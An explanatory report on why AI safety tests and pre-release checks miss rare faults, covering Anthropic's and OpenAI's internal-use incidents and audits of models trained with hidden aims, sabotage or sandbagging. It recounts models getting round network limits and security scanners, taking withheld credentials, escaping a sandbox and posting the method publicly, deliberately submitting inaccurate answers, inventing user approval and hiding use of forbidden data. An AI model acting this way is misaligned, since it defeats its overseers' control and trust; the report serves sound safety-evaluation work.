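A test that finds nothing still limits how common the fault can be. The usual limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

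highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the *rule of three*, a model that shows no faults in 1 million conversations could plausibly still have a true fault rate as high as three in a million. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. If each had one conversation a week with the same model, that rate would mean 2,100 faults a week. Even a fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations would appear about 70 times a week.

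The rule of three assumes that the grader notices every fault. If it notices only half, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ n. An audit for unknown faults needs an even wider margin of error, because a single odd reply is easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues assumed, with little evidence, that their audit would reliably catch any new kind of misalignment that appeared at least ten times among some 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. The audit found none. After allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out only those more common than about 1 in 35,000 conversations. The rule of three would have given a limit of 1 in 233,000.

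#### Looking where the fault is likely

Testers can find a rare failure more easily by sampling more of the risky conversations. Suppose, in an invented example, that a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and that 1% of conversations produce 90% of these failures. Within that 1%, the failure occurs about once in 111,000 conversations, so a simulation of 1 million of them would almost certainly show it. Dividing the measured rate by 100 would give the contribution of these risky conversations to the overall failure rate.

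Focusing on the riskiest 1% of conversations works only if the researchers know which conversations are risky. If the failure comes from an unexpected kind of request, focusing on the wrong 1% could make it harder to find. Tests that people design to provoke failures, including attacks by experts, have the same limitation but can create situations that have never occurred. OpenAI therefore describes deployment simulation as an addition to such tests. It does not expect the simulation to measure faults rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

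### What past conversations leave out

The forecasts cover only part of what people do with OpenAI's models. The researchers used conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, developers who connect to the models through their own software, and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If people who choose not to share their data behave differently, the forecasts may not apply to them.

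#### Agents and their tools

A coding agent may use hundreds of tools in one task, and each result can depend on files or websites that have since changed. Letting an untested model act on the live systems would avoid this problem but could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding tasks done by OpenAI staff, the researchers instead had another AI model invent plausible tool results.

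The invented results were easy to spot at first. When GPT-5.4 was shown a real ending and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to some services. GPT-5.4 then chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing. A more capable model might notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

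OpenAI has since used the method before a major release. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may be better behaved, but it was also less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. A monitor that relies on that reasoning would raise fewer flags even if the behaviour stayed the same.

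Simulation also helps catch simpler faults. The bank Nubank tests customer-service agents by running 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that these tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration before customers encountered them. The bank still decides whether to deploy an agent based on results with real customers.

#### The same grader before and after

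OpenAI forecasts how often an AI grader will flag a fault, and the grader can be wrong. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 1 reply in 100,000 has a fault, and that the grader flags it along with 10 replies that don't. The simulation would forecast 11 faults per 100,000, and the grader would find 11 after release. The forecast would match the measured rate but be 11 times the true rate. Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but people have to check a sample of the replies to find out whether the grader is right. The researchers used graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier releases, and they acknowledge that these may be imperfect.

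OpenAI also chose the categories, ran the graders and owns the data. Its researchers did report their failed hypothesis and correct an error that had favoured their method, but outsiders cannot repeat the study on the same conversations.

Outside testers can make rougher predictions by replaying public conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside testers also usually cannot see a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI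 models, so it may be less useful for predicting how another company's models will behave.

#### New uses

People use a more capable model for tasks they would not have tried with the previous one, so conversations with the old model contain few examples of those tasks. All the models in the main study belonged to the GPT-5 series and did broadly similar work. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

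The way a model is used often changes after its release. On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a section to its system card about "dots", always-on agents that use the model. Past chats, in which a person reads each reply before sending the next message, are a poor guide to how an agent will behave when it works unattended. A limited release could supply the first realistic examples for a simulation, but the earliest users would encounter any faults before the developer had measured them.

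## Faults in AI models that appeared only after internal release

A developer's own staff are usually the first to use a new AI model for real work. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported that this use had exposed serious faults their tests had missed. Both companies were frank, but they were reporting on themselves and could include only the faults that somebody noticed.

### The 24 hours before Claude Mythos Preview entered internal use

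Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour check of the model's first usable version. During the check, Anthropic let only a small group use the model and kept it out of internal tools such as Claude Code, in which a model can run commands and edit files by itself. Staff from the alignment, security and interpretability teams (interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. The table lists the main ones.

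| Assessment | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| An automated audit using invented scenarios | Deception, help with misuse and other unwanted behaviour |
| The same audit, with the model's internal signs of recognising a test suppressed | Good behaviour that depends on being tested |
| Tests of skill at evading safeguards | Whether the model could get past a monitor |
| Checks for sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose | Dangerous abilities that the model hides |
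| Tests of reasoning without written working | Planning that a monitor could not read |
| A replay of a week of real coding requests from staff | Behaviour in ordinary internal work |
| A review of the model's recent behaviour in training | Cheating and other bad habits |
| Attempts by security specialists to provoke theft | Willingness to steal the model's weights or the company's most sensitive cryptographic keys |

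The team found no evidence that the model consistently pursued goals of its own. Even under pressure, the model refused to help steal its weights, the numbers that would let someone else run a copy. In one test it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. The team recommended going ahead with internal use, research leadership agreed, and it began on 24 February.

The check found that the model was much better than its predecessor at finishing a hidden side task without a monitor flagging it. The model could also reason better without writing anything down, and it sometimes knowingly submitted wrong proofs. Anthropic judged that such problems were harder to spot than before but still detectable. These findings were a reason to rely less on monitoring, the next line of defence.

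### What internal use brought out

Anthropic later observed a few dozen significant incidents. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, it stopped all similar jobs, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another early version posted internal technical material on a public site, which the user had not wanted. In several cases, the model obtained login credentials that staff had deliberately withheld.

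In rare cases the model also tried to hide what it had done. One early version came across the exact answer to a question by a method it had been told not to use. It then worked out its own answer and noted in its written reasoning that this answer should not be too accurate.

One of the most serious incidents happened in a test of a version already in internal use. A simulated user asked the model to break out of an isolated computer and contact the researcher in charge. It did so, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. The isolated computer did not hold the model's weights, and Anthropic saw no sign that the model could reach internal systems from there. A similar test before internal release might have exposed this behaviour.

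Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden aim. Nearly all of the incidents involved early versions, and the company adjusted the model's training several times in response. It reports that the final version is greatly improved but not free of the problem. It also admits that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first allowed internal use.

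Some of the incidents may stem from faults that arose after the February check, which therefore could not have caught them. Anthropic describes the check only for the first usable version of the model, and it continued training the model afterwards. But the company counts the most concerning behaviours among those the check failed to catch.

### Why the check missed them

Anthropic's first explanation is that the automated audit could not convincingly imitate very long sessions, and that many of the worst behaviours were rare. The check was therefore weakest for long sessions in which a model acts by itself, which were the company's main concern.

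The formula for rare faults shows how much a fault's rarity could affect the chance of catching it. Anthropic puts attempts to get around restrictions at under 0.01% of completions (single model outputs). It puts rule-breaking followed by concealment at under 0.001% of interactions, and clearly dishonest acts, such as planting a flaw in software and then claiming to have discovered it, at under 0.0002% of completions. The sample sizes in the table are illustrative because Anthropic does not say how many completions the 24-hour check covered.

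| Rate of the behaviour | Chance of at least one case in 3,000 samples | In 30,000 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 26% | 95% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 3% | 26% | 300,000 |
| 0.0002% (1 in 500,000) | 0.6% | 6% | 1.5 million |

Anthropic's figures are upper limits on the real chances, and they come from ordinary internal work. A scenario designed to elicit a behaviour could produce it far more often. But a designer first has to think of such a scenario, and someone or something has to notice the result.

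The second explanation is that only a few people could use the model during the check, which limited the variety of tasks it was given. The replay of a week of coding requests could make up for only part of this, because staff had written those requests for older models, so they could not include work that nobody yet trusted a model to do. Once staff had Mythos Preview, they often gave it more access and checked on it less.

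Finally, the 24-hour limit encouraged the team to concentrate on the most blatant failures. That is sensible for a single day of testing, since a model that would steal its own weights clearly should not be released internally. But some faults appear only after a long session. Some tests also fail the first time for technical reasons, so Anthropic plans to rehearse them.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because some signs of the behaviour had appeared during training. An automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts from across training found attempts to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes, and attempts to gain forbidden access in about 0.2%. At those rates, a random sample of 3,000 episodes would have a 78% chance of including at least one attempt to get around network restrictions, and would almost certainly include an attempt to gain forbidden access.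 The review covers much of the training, so the rates may have been different by February. Still, Anthropic says its monitoring had shown loosely similar behaviour, and that it was unclear whether this would carry over to real use.

One of the four steps from a fault to a hold is recognising what a finding means, and that was part of the difficulty here. It was harder than it looks in hindsight, because earlier Claude models had also cut corners in training, and a gate that held back every model for doing so might never let one through.

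#### Better behaviour and greater risk

The tests were also too narrow to measure overall risk. On every assessment that isolated the model's inclinations, all the versions of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used looked safer than Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model. Anthropic still thinks Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any model it had released. It compares the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places.

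The expected harm depends on three things:

expected harm = number of uses × chance of a harmful act per use × harm per act

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model misbehaves half as often per task as the old one, but staff give it three times as much unsupervised work and each mistake does four times as much damage. The expected harm is then 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 times as great. A gate that compares only how often the two models misbehave per task would still pass the new one.

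### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI was similarly surprised by a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. While a limited number of staff were using it under monitoring, it began to do things that the company's existing tests had not shown.

One of these faults was the unauthorised posting to a public code repository. Staff had told the model to report its results only on the company's Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on included instructions to submit them to the repository. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent about an hour finding a way past the controls meant to stop it. Earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. The weakness in the controls may have existed all along and caused no harm only because no earlier model had persisted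 long enough to find it.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A security scanner blocked the attempt, so the model disguised what the scanner was looking for. It disclosed this openly in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. Anyone who read the whole session could have seen this, but many safety controls for AI systems evaluate one action at a time.

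OpenAI paused access and used the incidents to write new tests. It found that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in use, which is some evidence that the tests are valid. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the new model to do better. A new monitor follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This helps with false alarms, but it leaves the decision to a person who wants the task finished.

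The replays that OpenAI used to test the new safeguards covered only a small set of earlier cases. The model did not always attempt the same thing again, and OpenAI could not fully recreate the original conditions. In one case that the safeguards missed and OpenAI rated low-severity, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out and did nothing. Severity ratings are more informative to reviewers when they are based on the harm an action could have caused, not just its outcome.

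OpenAI then restored limited access to the model. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards during internal use. That same month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

#### Had the model passed a gate?

OpenAI's account does not establish that the model had passed a readiness gate before staff first used it. The company says its "existing pre-deployment evaluations" did not capture the failures, but it does not mention a required decision, a score that would have blocked internal use, or anyone who approved the release. The safety review that OpenAI now requires before each new stage may not have been in force then. The case is therefore good evidence that the tests had gaps, but weaker evidence of how a readiness gate performs.

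OpenAI's decision to let staff use the model again looks much more like a gate. The company had a reason to keep the model out of use, and it built safeguards and tested them against known failures before restoring access. This second decision was better informed than the first could have been, because the company now knew which failures to look for.

### What happened with later Claude models

Anthropic promised to repeat the 24-hour check, which had its own section in the system card for Mythos Preview. There is no such section in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 or the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may have repeated the check anyway, but a reader who compares the cards section by section will not find a second result, and so cannot tell whether the rehearsals helped.

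Anthropic included the more realistic testing it had promised in its wider assessment of Mythos 5. It audited the model using Anthropic's own code and real isolated computers, and the model seemed to have difficulty telling these audits from ordinary use. Other tests on the company's internal infrastructure looked for concealment, which early versions of Mythos Preview had shown in use. All the Claude models tested sometimes hid that they had seen data they were not supposed to use, and they were less likely to admit it when the instructions described using the data as cheating. Mythos 5 hid this about as often as the others, but was much more likely to volunteer it.

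Monitoring of internal use continued to find faults in each new model.

| Model and date of system card | Examples from internal use | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Getting around restrictions; starting helper agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Under 0.01% of completions for each |
| Mythos 5, June | Getting around restrictions; inventing a user's approval and then acting on it | Under 0.01% for each |
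| Opus 5, July | Getting around safety filters and network limits; an early version guessed passwords after being logged out | Under 0.01% |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Overstating what the user had authorised; starting helper agents with permission checks switched off | Under 0.01% |

The table's limits are identical, so the table would not show a change below them, such as a fall from 0.009% to 0.001% or the reverse. However, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 got around restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview, and it describes the rate for Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5's. Even at a steady rate, incidents will increase if staff use the models more.

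Unlike in the February cases, Anthropic knew about this kind of fault before each of these later releases and judged it acceptable. That resembles the pattern Vaughan found before the Challenger accident, in which each safe flight made the known damage easier to accept. Anthropic has some grounds for its judgement, since the models were trying to finish users' tasks and it found no overtly malicious acts. In the card for Mythos 5.1, however, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in earlier cards to "low", because of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

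Tests can also give little coverage to situations where internal use has already revealed faults. In June, Anthropic reported that several copies of Mythos 5, accidentally sharing a workspace, had shut down one another's processes and tried to protect their own with decoys. In July, it used Mythos 5 to check a draft of Opus 5's alignment assessment against internal records. The review found that the automated audit had limited coverage of multi-agent settings. Anthropic broadly agreed and said it would add such settings.

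### A failed gate or a coarse first filter?

Anthropic describes two purposes for the February check, and whether it failed depends on which one is used to judge it. The first was to gain assurance that the model would not damage internal infrastructure. The check failed at this, since an early version shut down colleagues' jobs and other versions obtained credentials they were not supposed to have. The second was to reduce the risk of a misaligned model acting against the company from inside its systems. The check found no sign of this, and nothing Anthropic has reported from later use contradicts that result.

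Anthropic calls the exercise a "coarse go/no-go check" on the most acute risks. It published that description six weeks after internal use began, when it already knew what the check had missed. The team may well have seen the check that way from the start, but the result would be easier to judge if they had written down its purpose in advance.

There is a good case for a coarse filter. It took Anthropic one day and would probably have stopped a model that was willing to steal its own weights. Monitoring then found subtler faults in time for Anthropic to change the model's training before giving the final version to outside partners. Nobody has reported serious harm from the incidents that occurred in the meantime.

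The argument holds only if monitoring can catch what the check misses. Much of Anthropic's monitoring reads records after the event, so it can reveal a leak but can't prevent it. Some safeguards act immediately. When an early version of the model tried to disguise a command that Claude Code had just blocked, another control stopped the attempt. Anthropic added other safeguards, such as filters, only after finding that the model had put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open.

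The check and the monitoring may also miss the same things. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to summarise and rate the training transcripts of Mythos Preview. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that when evaluators come mostly from the same model family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. If so, the second check adds less than it appears to.

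New models may also be harder to monitor. Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected and at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company has warned that models may understand how they are monitored better than researchers believe. One response is to test the monitors. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI has tried its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable the monitors.

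No outside rule requires Anthropic to keep the February check. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote to meet its legal duties has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic promised the check in a system card, and could shorten or drop it when a schedule was tight.

Even if the check is seen as a coarse filter, Anthropic gave too much weight to a pass. It had hardly tested the long sessions it was most concerned about, yet it went straight from a small group of testers to widespread internal use. OpenAI limited access to its long-running model at first, so it had less to shut down when problems began. Anthropic could have done the same, for instance by letting only a few teams run long tasks in the first weeks.

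## How to measure what a gate misses

Anthropic's 24-hour check found several faults in Claude Mythos Preview and missed others, but nobody can calculate its detection rate from what the company has published. The calculation requires the total number of target faults the model had when staff ran the check. A gate's own results never include that total, because they list only the faults that were noticed.

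### Why completion rates and holds are not enough

A completion rate measures only one of the four steps from a fault to a hold, so a team that completes every item may detect nearly all the faults or hardly any.

The number of holds depends on both how many faulty systems reach the gate and what share of them it stops. Suppose 100 faulty systems reach one gate, which stops 20% of them, and 25 reach another, which stops 80%. Both gates produce 20 holds, but the first lets 80 faulty systems through and the second only five.

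In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with self-driving cars. California had companies report how far their test cars drove and how often the automated system disengaged. But the companies chose their own vehicles and routes, so a low disengagement rate could mean a good system or easy roads. Federal crash reports are even harder to compare because they don't adjust for how much each company's cars drive.

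### Counting escapes

The simplest estimate uses the faults that people eventually learn about:

estimated detection rate = faults found at the gate ÷ (faults found at the gate + known escapes)

If a gate finds 12 faults and 8 more appear later, it found 60% of the 20 known faults. The table shows how this estimate changes when the count is wrong.

| What the simple count left out | Corrected calculation | Detection rate |
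|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 ÷ 20 | 60% |
| Ten more faults are still hidden | 12 ÷ 30 | 40% |
| Three of the eight later faults arose after the gate | 12 ÷ 17 | 71% |
| Two of the 12 findings were false alarms | 10 ÷ 18 | 56% |

Hidden faults always make the gate look better than it is. On the day of a release, before anything has gone wrong, the gate's estimated catch rate is 100%, and it can only fall as escapes are found. A fair comparison between an old gate and a new one therefore needs similar periods of use and similar monitoring. Better monitoring finds more escapes, which makes the gate look worse, so a company judged on its escapes has a reason to monitor less.

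Leaving out faults that arose after the gate requires evidence of what the system was like when it passed. An AI developer that has kept the version it tested can give it the task that later exposed the fault. If that version misbehaves, the gate missed the fault. If it doesn't, the fault may still have been present, because a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 attempts will usually not appear in 100 reruns.

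The number of misses also depends on what counts as one fault. Anthropic reported a few dozen significant incidents with Mythos Preview, but several attempts to obtain forbidden credentials might all come from the same tendency. Counting incidents would then make the gate look worse than counting tendencies would.

Even a few missed problems can suggest that a gate is missing others, though they don't give a miss rate. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and noted some minor misbehaviour that the company's alignment assessment had not caught. METR inferred that similar behaviours might remain undetected. It also thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the assessment's results.

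A second team can help estimate how many faults are still hidden, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 12 faults, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10, which suggests that it detects 60% of faults and that there are 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 in total. Together the teams found 16, so about 4 are still hidden.

Both teams must examine the system before anyone fixes it, and they must work independently. If both mostly find the obvious faults, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate of hidden faults will be too low.

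### Planting faults

Testers can avoid guessing the number of faults by planting some themselves. If the gate finds 14 of 20 planted faults, the estimated detection rate is 70%. With p as the share found, n as the number planted and z = 1.96, a standard formula for the 95% interval is:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

This gives a range of roughly 48% to 85%, so the gate might miss anywhere from about one in seven to about half of such faults. If it found 140 of 200, the range would narrow to 63–76%.

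#### Covert tests at American airports

To test what airport security checkpoints miss, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sends staff or recruits through as passengers with hidden guns or imitation bombs. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, shows how much the results depend on who runs the tests.

TSA had airport staff run most of these tests and sent headquarters teams to repeat some of them. GAO analysed about 15,600 tests from October 2016 to March 2018. In each six-month period, airport staff's checkpoint tests showed higher detection rates than the headquarters teams' tests of the same scenarios, and the gap exceeded TSA's own limit. The gap for checked baggage was within the limit.

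GAO found likely reasons for the airport staff's higher figures. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said that colleagues often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. Local teams also bought some of the parts for their imitation bombs, so some bombs were probably easier to spot than others. TSA was reporting these higher figures to the White House budget office.

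A separate TSA inspection office had stricter methods. It chose airports at random and told the local security director about a test only shortly before it began. Its testers went through several checkpoints at the same time and left after the first round, before word could spread. The office also decided in advance which results it would exclude, so nobody could drop inconvenient ones later.

The detection rates are classified. International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* cites an unnamed source, quoted by ABC News, who said screeners failed about 80% of a separate set of tests by the department's inspector general. An anonymous source is weak evidence, but a failure rate that high would be hard to infer from the number of weapons screeners confiscate.

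#### Hidden aims in AI models

Marks and colleagues applied the same idea to AI in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking and to conceal that aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

All four teams examined the same model, so the 75% result indicates how often a team finds that model's hidden aim, not what share of hidden aims such an audit catches. Estimating that share would take many models with different aims. The same people also can't take the test again, because they know the answer.

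AI auditors can repeat this test. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, by Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), reports that a single AI auditor found the model's hidden aim in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many auditors raised this to 42%. These rates may be lower for other models because the researchers developed the auditors on this one. Tools for examining the model's internal activity and searching its training data were key to success, which suggests that outside testers who can only chat with a model would do worse.

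In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two models without this training. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to judge the five models and classified all of them correctly.

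The automated auditor's scores and summaries exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but this evidence disappeared when it averaged and summarised thousands of them. Bowman found the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. If a developer removed the human reader to save time, the gate could therefore catch far fewer saboteurs, even with the same number of tests.

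Catching three out of three such models is also limited evidence that a gate is reliable, because a gate that catches only half of them would catch all three one time in eight.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a much worse result from the UK's AI Security Institute. One team built five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they did badly on purpose in some tests. The team gave the other three harmless but odd habits to mislead the auditors. In the first phase, the auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three of the others.

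| Test | Planted faults found | Sound models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | One aim, found by 3 of 4 teams | None in the test |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

Taylor and colleagues warn that they cannot estimate a detection rate from one team of auditors and ten models, five of them from a practice round. Their result does show that an audit needs sound models as well as faulty ones, because auditors who flag every model would find every planted fault.

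### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

A planted-fault test measures how well a gate detects the faults that somebody chose to plant. Sheshadri and colleagues show how much the planting method matters. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a bias towards Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations. They trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

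An AI auditor investigated each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts, and the best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. Averaged across all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained with the easiest combination of methods and 22.2% for those trained with the hardest, although the 14 behaviours were the same. A developer that tested its gate only on the easiest models would measure a detection rate more than twice as high as on the hardest.

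Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones because training on a single behaviour can leave clear traces inside a model. They can also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained models directly to underperform, so a monitor could not find a plan to underperform in written reasoning.

Testers also have to check that each planted fault works. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models. Only seven showed the intended behaviour in more than half of their replies to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. If a gate finds 14 of 20 planted faults, it appears to catch 70%. But if four of the six it missed never worked, it found 14 of 16 real faults, or 88%.

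The saboteurs in Anthropic's test were deliberately easy to catch, since the researchers had not trained them to hide. Bowman also knew that he was looking for sabotage, whereas an auditor of a new model does not know what, if anything, is wrong with it. About a month after the researchers published this success, Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview missed rare misconduct that tended to appear in long sessions.

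More realistic tests could use faults that a gate actually missed. Anthropic could keep the early versions of Mythos Preview that misbehaved in use and include them, unlabelled, in later checks. This would measure whether the gate had improved at finding known kinds of fault, but not how well it finds new ones.

### Varying the gate

Another approach is to compare outcomes with and without a gate. Organisations with many sites can stagger its introduction at random, as in the Norwegian trial of the surgical checklist. Such a trial estimates how much harm the gate prevents but does not measure its detection rate.

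AI developers make too few major releases to compare gates by their escape rates. Suppose a better gate would cut the share of releases with a serious escape from 40% to 20%. Detecting that drop would take about 78 releases with the better gate and 78 without it, according to the sample-size formula used for surgical trials. Models would also change so much over that many releases that the early and late ones would hardly be comparable.

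A developer has many more training versions, internal teams and tasks than releases. For example, it could give every version a short check and a randomly chosen half a longer one too, then see whether the longer check finds faults that would otherwise have appeared in monitored use. Versions of the same model share many faults, so 50 versions would provide much less evidence than 50 unrelated models.

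Developers can also vary the tools within a gate, since adding one can lower the detection rate for some faults. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditor summaries from an automated tester, it found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17. But it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60, because it relied on the summaries and explored less by itself.

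### Why most holds can be mistaken

Suppose a gate detects 90% of the models with a dangerous fault and wrongly holds only 5% of sound ones. Most people would call this a good test. Whether they should believe a particular hold depends on how common the fault is:

share of holds that are mistaken = (1 − r) × f ÷ [(1 − r) × f + r × d]

Here r is the share of models with the fault, d is the detection rate and f is the share of sound models that the gate wrongly holds. The table applies this to 10,000 models.

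| Models with the fault | Correct holds | Mistaken holds | Share of holds that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 450 | 33% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | 500 | 98% |

The test is equally accurate in every row, and only the number of faulty models changes.

Planted-fault tests can hide this problem. Three of the five models in Anthropic's test were saboteurs, so even with a fairly high false-alarm rate, most of the models a gate flagged would have been saboteurs. The test also included only two sound models, too few to measure that rate. An audit that wrongly flagged half of all sound models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

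How common a fault is depends on how it is defined. Nearly every advanced model may sometimes cut corners, so a gate that tests for this will seldom raise a false alarm. Models that conceal a plan to harm their developer may be very rare, and if so, most alarms about them will be false.

Sending every hold to an independent second check of the same accuracy would reduce the share of holds that are mistaken. With a fault rate of 1%, the second check would confirm 81 of the 90 correct holds and about 25 of the 495 mistaken ones, so the mistaken share would fall from 85% to 23%. However, nine additional dangerous models would get through, and the mistaken share would fall less if the same harmless habit triggered both checks.

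A gate can be worthwhile even if most of its holds are mistaken. In the 1% case, it produces 5.5 mistaken holds for each correct one. If each mistaken hold causes a one-day delay, the gate is worth having as long as stopping one dangerous model is worth 5.5 days of delay.

### What to record, and who should keep the records

Most of these estimates are impossible if nobody saved the right information before the transition.

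| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The target faults, and what will count as one fault | Counting escapes by a rule that nobody chose after seeing the results |
| The exact version tested, with its instructions and tools | Finding out whether a later fault was already present |
| Each check, the number of samples and the raw results | Telling a skipped check from one that missed the fault |
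| Doubts that testers could not measure | Recognising an early warning, such as the feeling that GPT-4o was slightly off |
| Each finding, the decision and the reasons for it | Separating escapes from faults that people accepted |
| A forecast of how often each fault will occur in use | Comparing the forecast with the rate measured after release |

After the transition, the developer also needs to log how much people use the system and what share of that use the developer monitors. Ten incidents in 1,000 tasks is a much higher rate than ten in 10 million. Someone should also follow up each hold, because otherwise false alarms and real findings look the same in the records.

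Lin and colleagues point out that the developer usually has the fullest records and an interest in the result. Outsiders are more independent but see less. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) says that, typically, internal teams can examine the whole system, trusted outside auditors and regulators see some or all of it, and independent researchers can only study how it responds.

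It would be sensible for the developer to keep the complete records and give an outside body a dated copy of the most important ones before each release. If the files are too sensitive to share, the developer could instead provide a cryptographic hash of each one, which is a short code calculated from the file. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the code to confirm that the file hasn't been changed. The list of planted faults should stay with someone who neither runs the gate nor answers to the people who do.

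Publishing every detection rate could help attackers, so TSA has good reason to keep its results secret. The same applies to tests of whether an AI model's safeguards stop it from helping with weapons. A regulator could still review such results confidentially and publish whether the developer had tested its gate properly.

The people who keep the records also need incentives to make them accurate. In 2018 TSA began to assess its airport security directors partly on whether their staff's test results were close to those of the headquarters teams, so reporting a high detection rate was no longer enough to make a director look good.

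Weaknesses found by testing also need to be fixed. Since 2015, TSA's inspectors had submitted nine weaknesses from covert tests to a process for fixing them. By September 2018, TSA had not formally resolved any of them, and in some cases it had taken up to seven months to decide which office should start work. GAO's recommendations included setting deadlines for these fixes, and GAO later reported that TSA had addressed or was addressing the recommendations.
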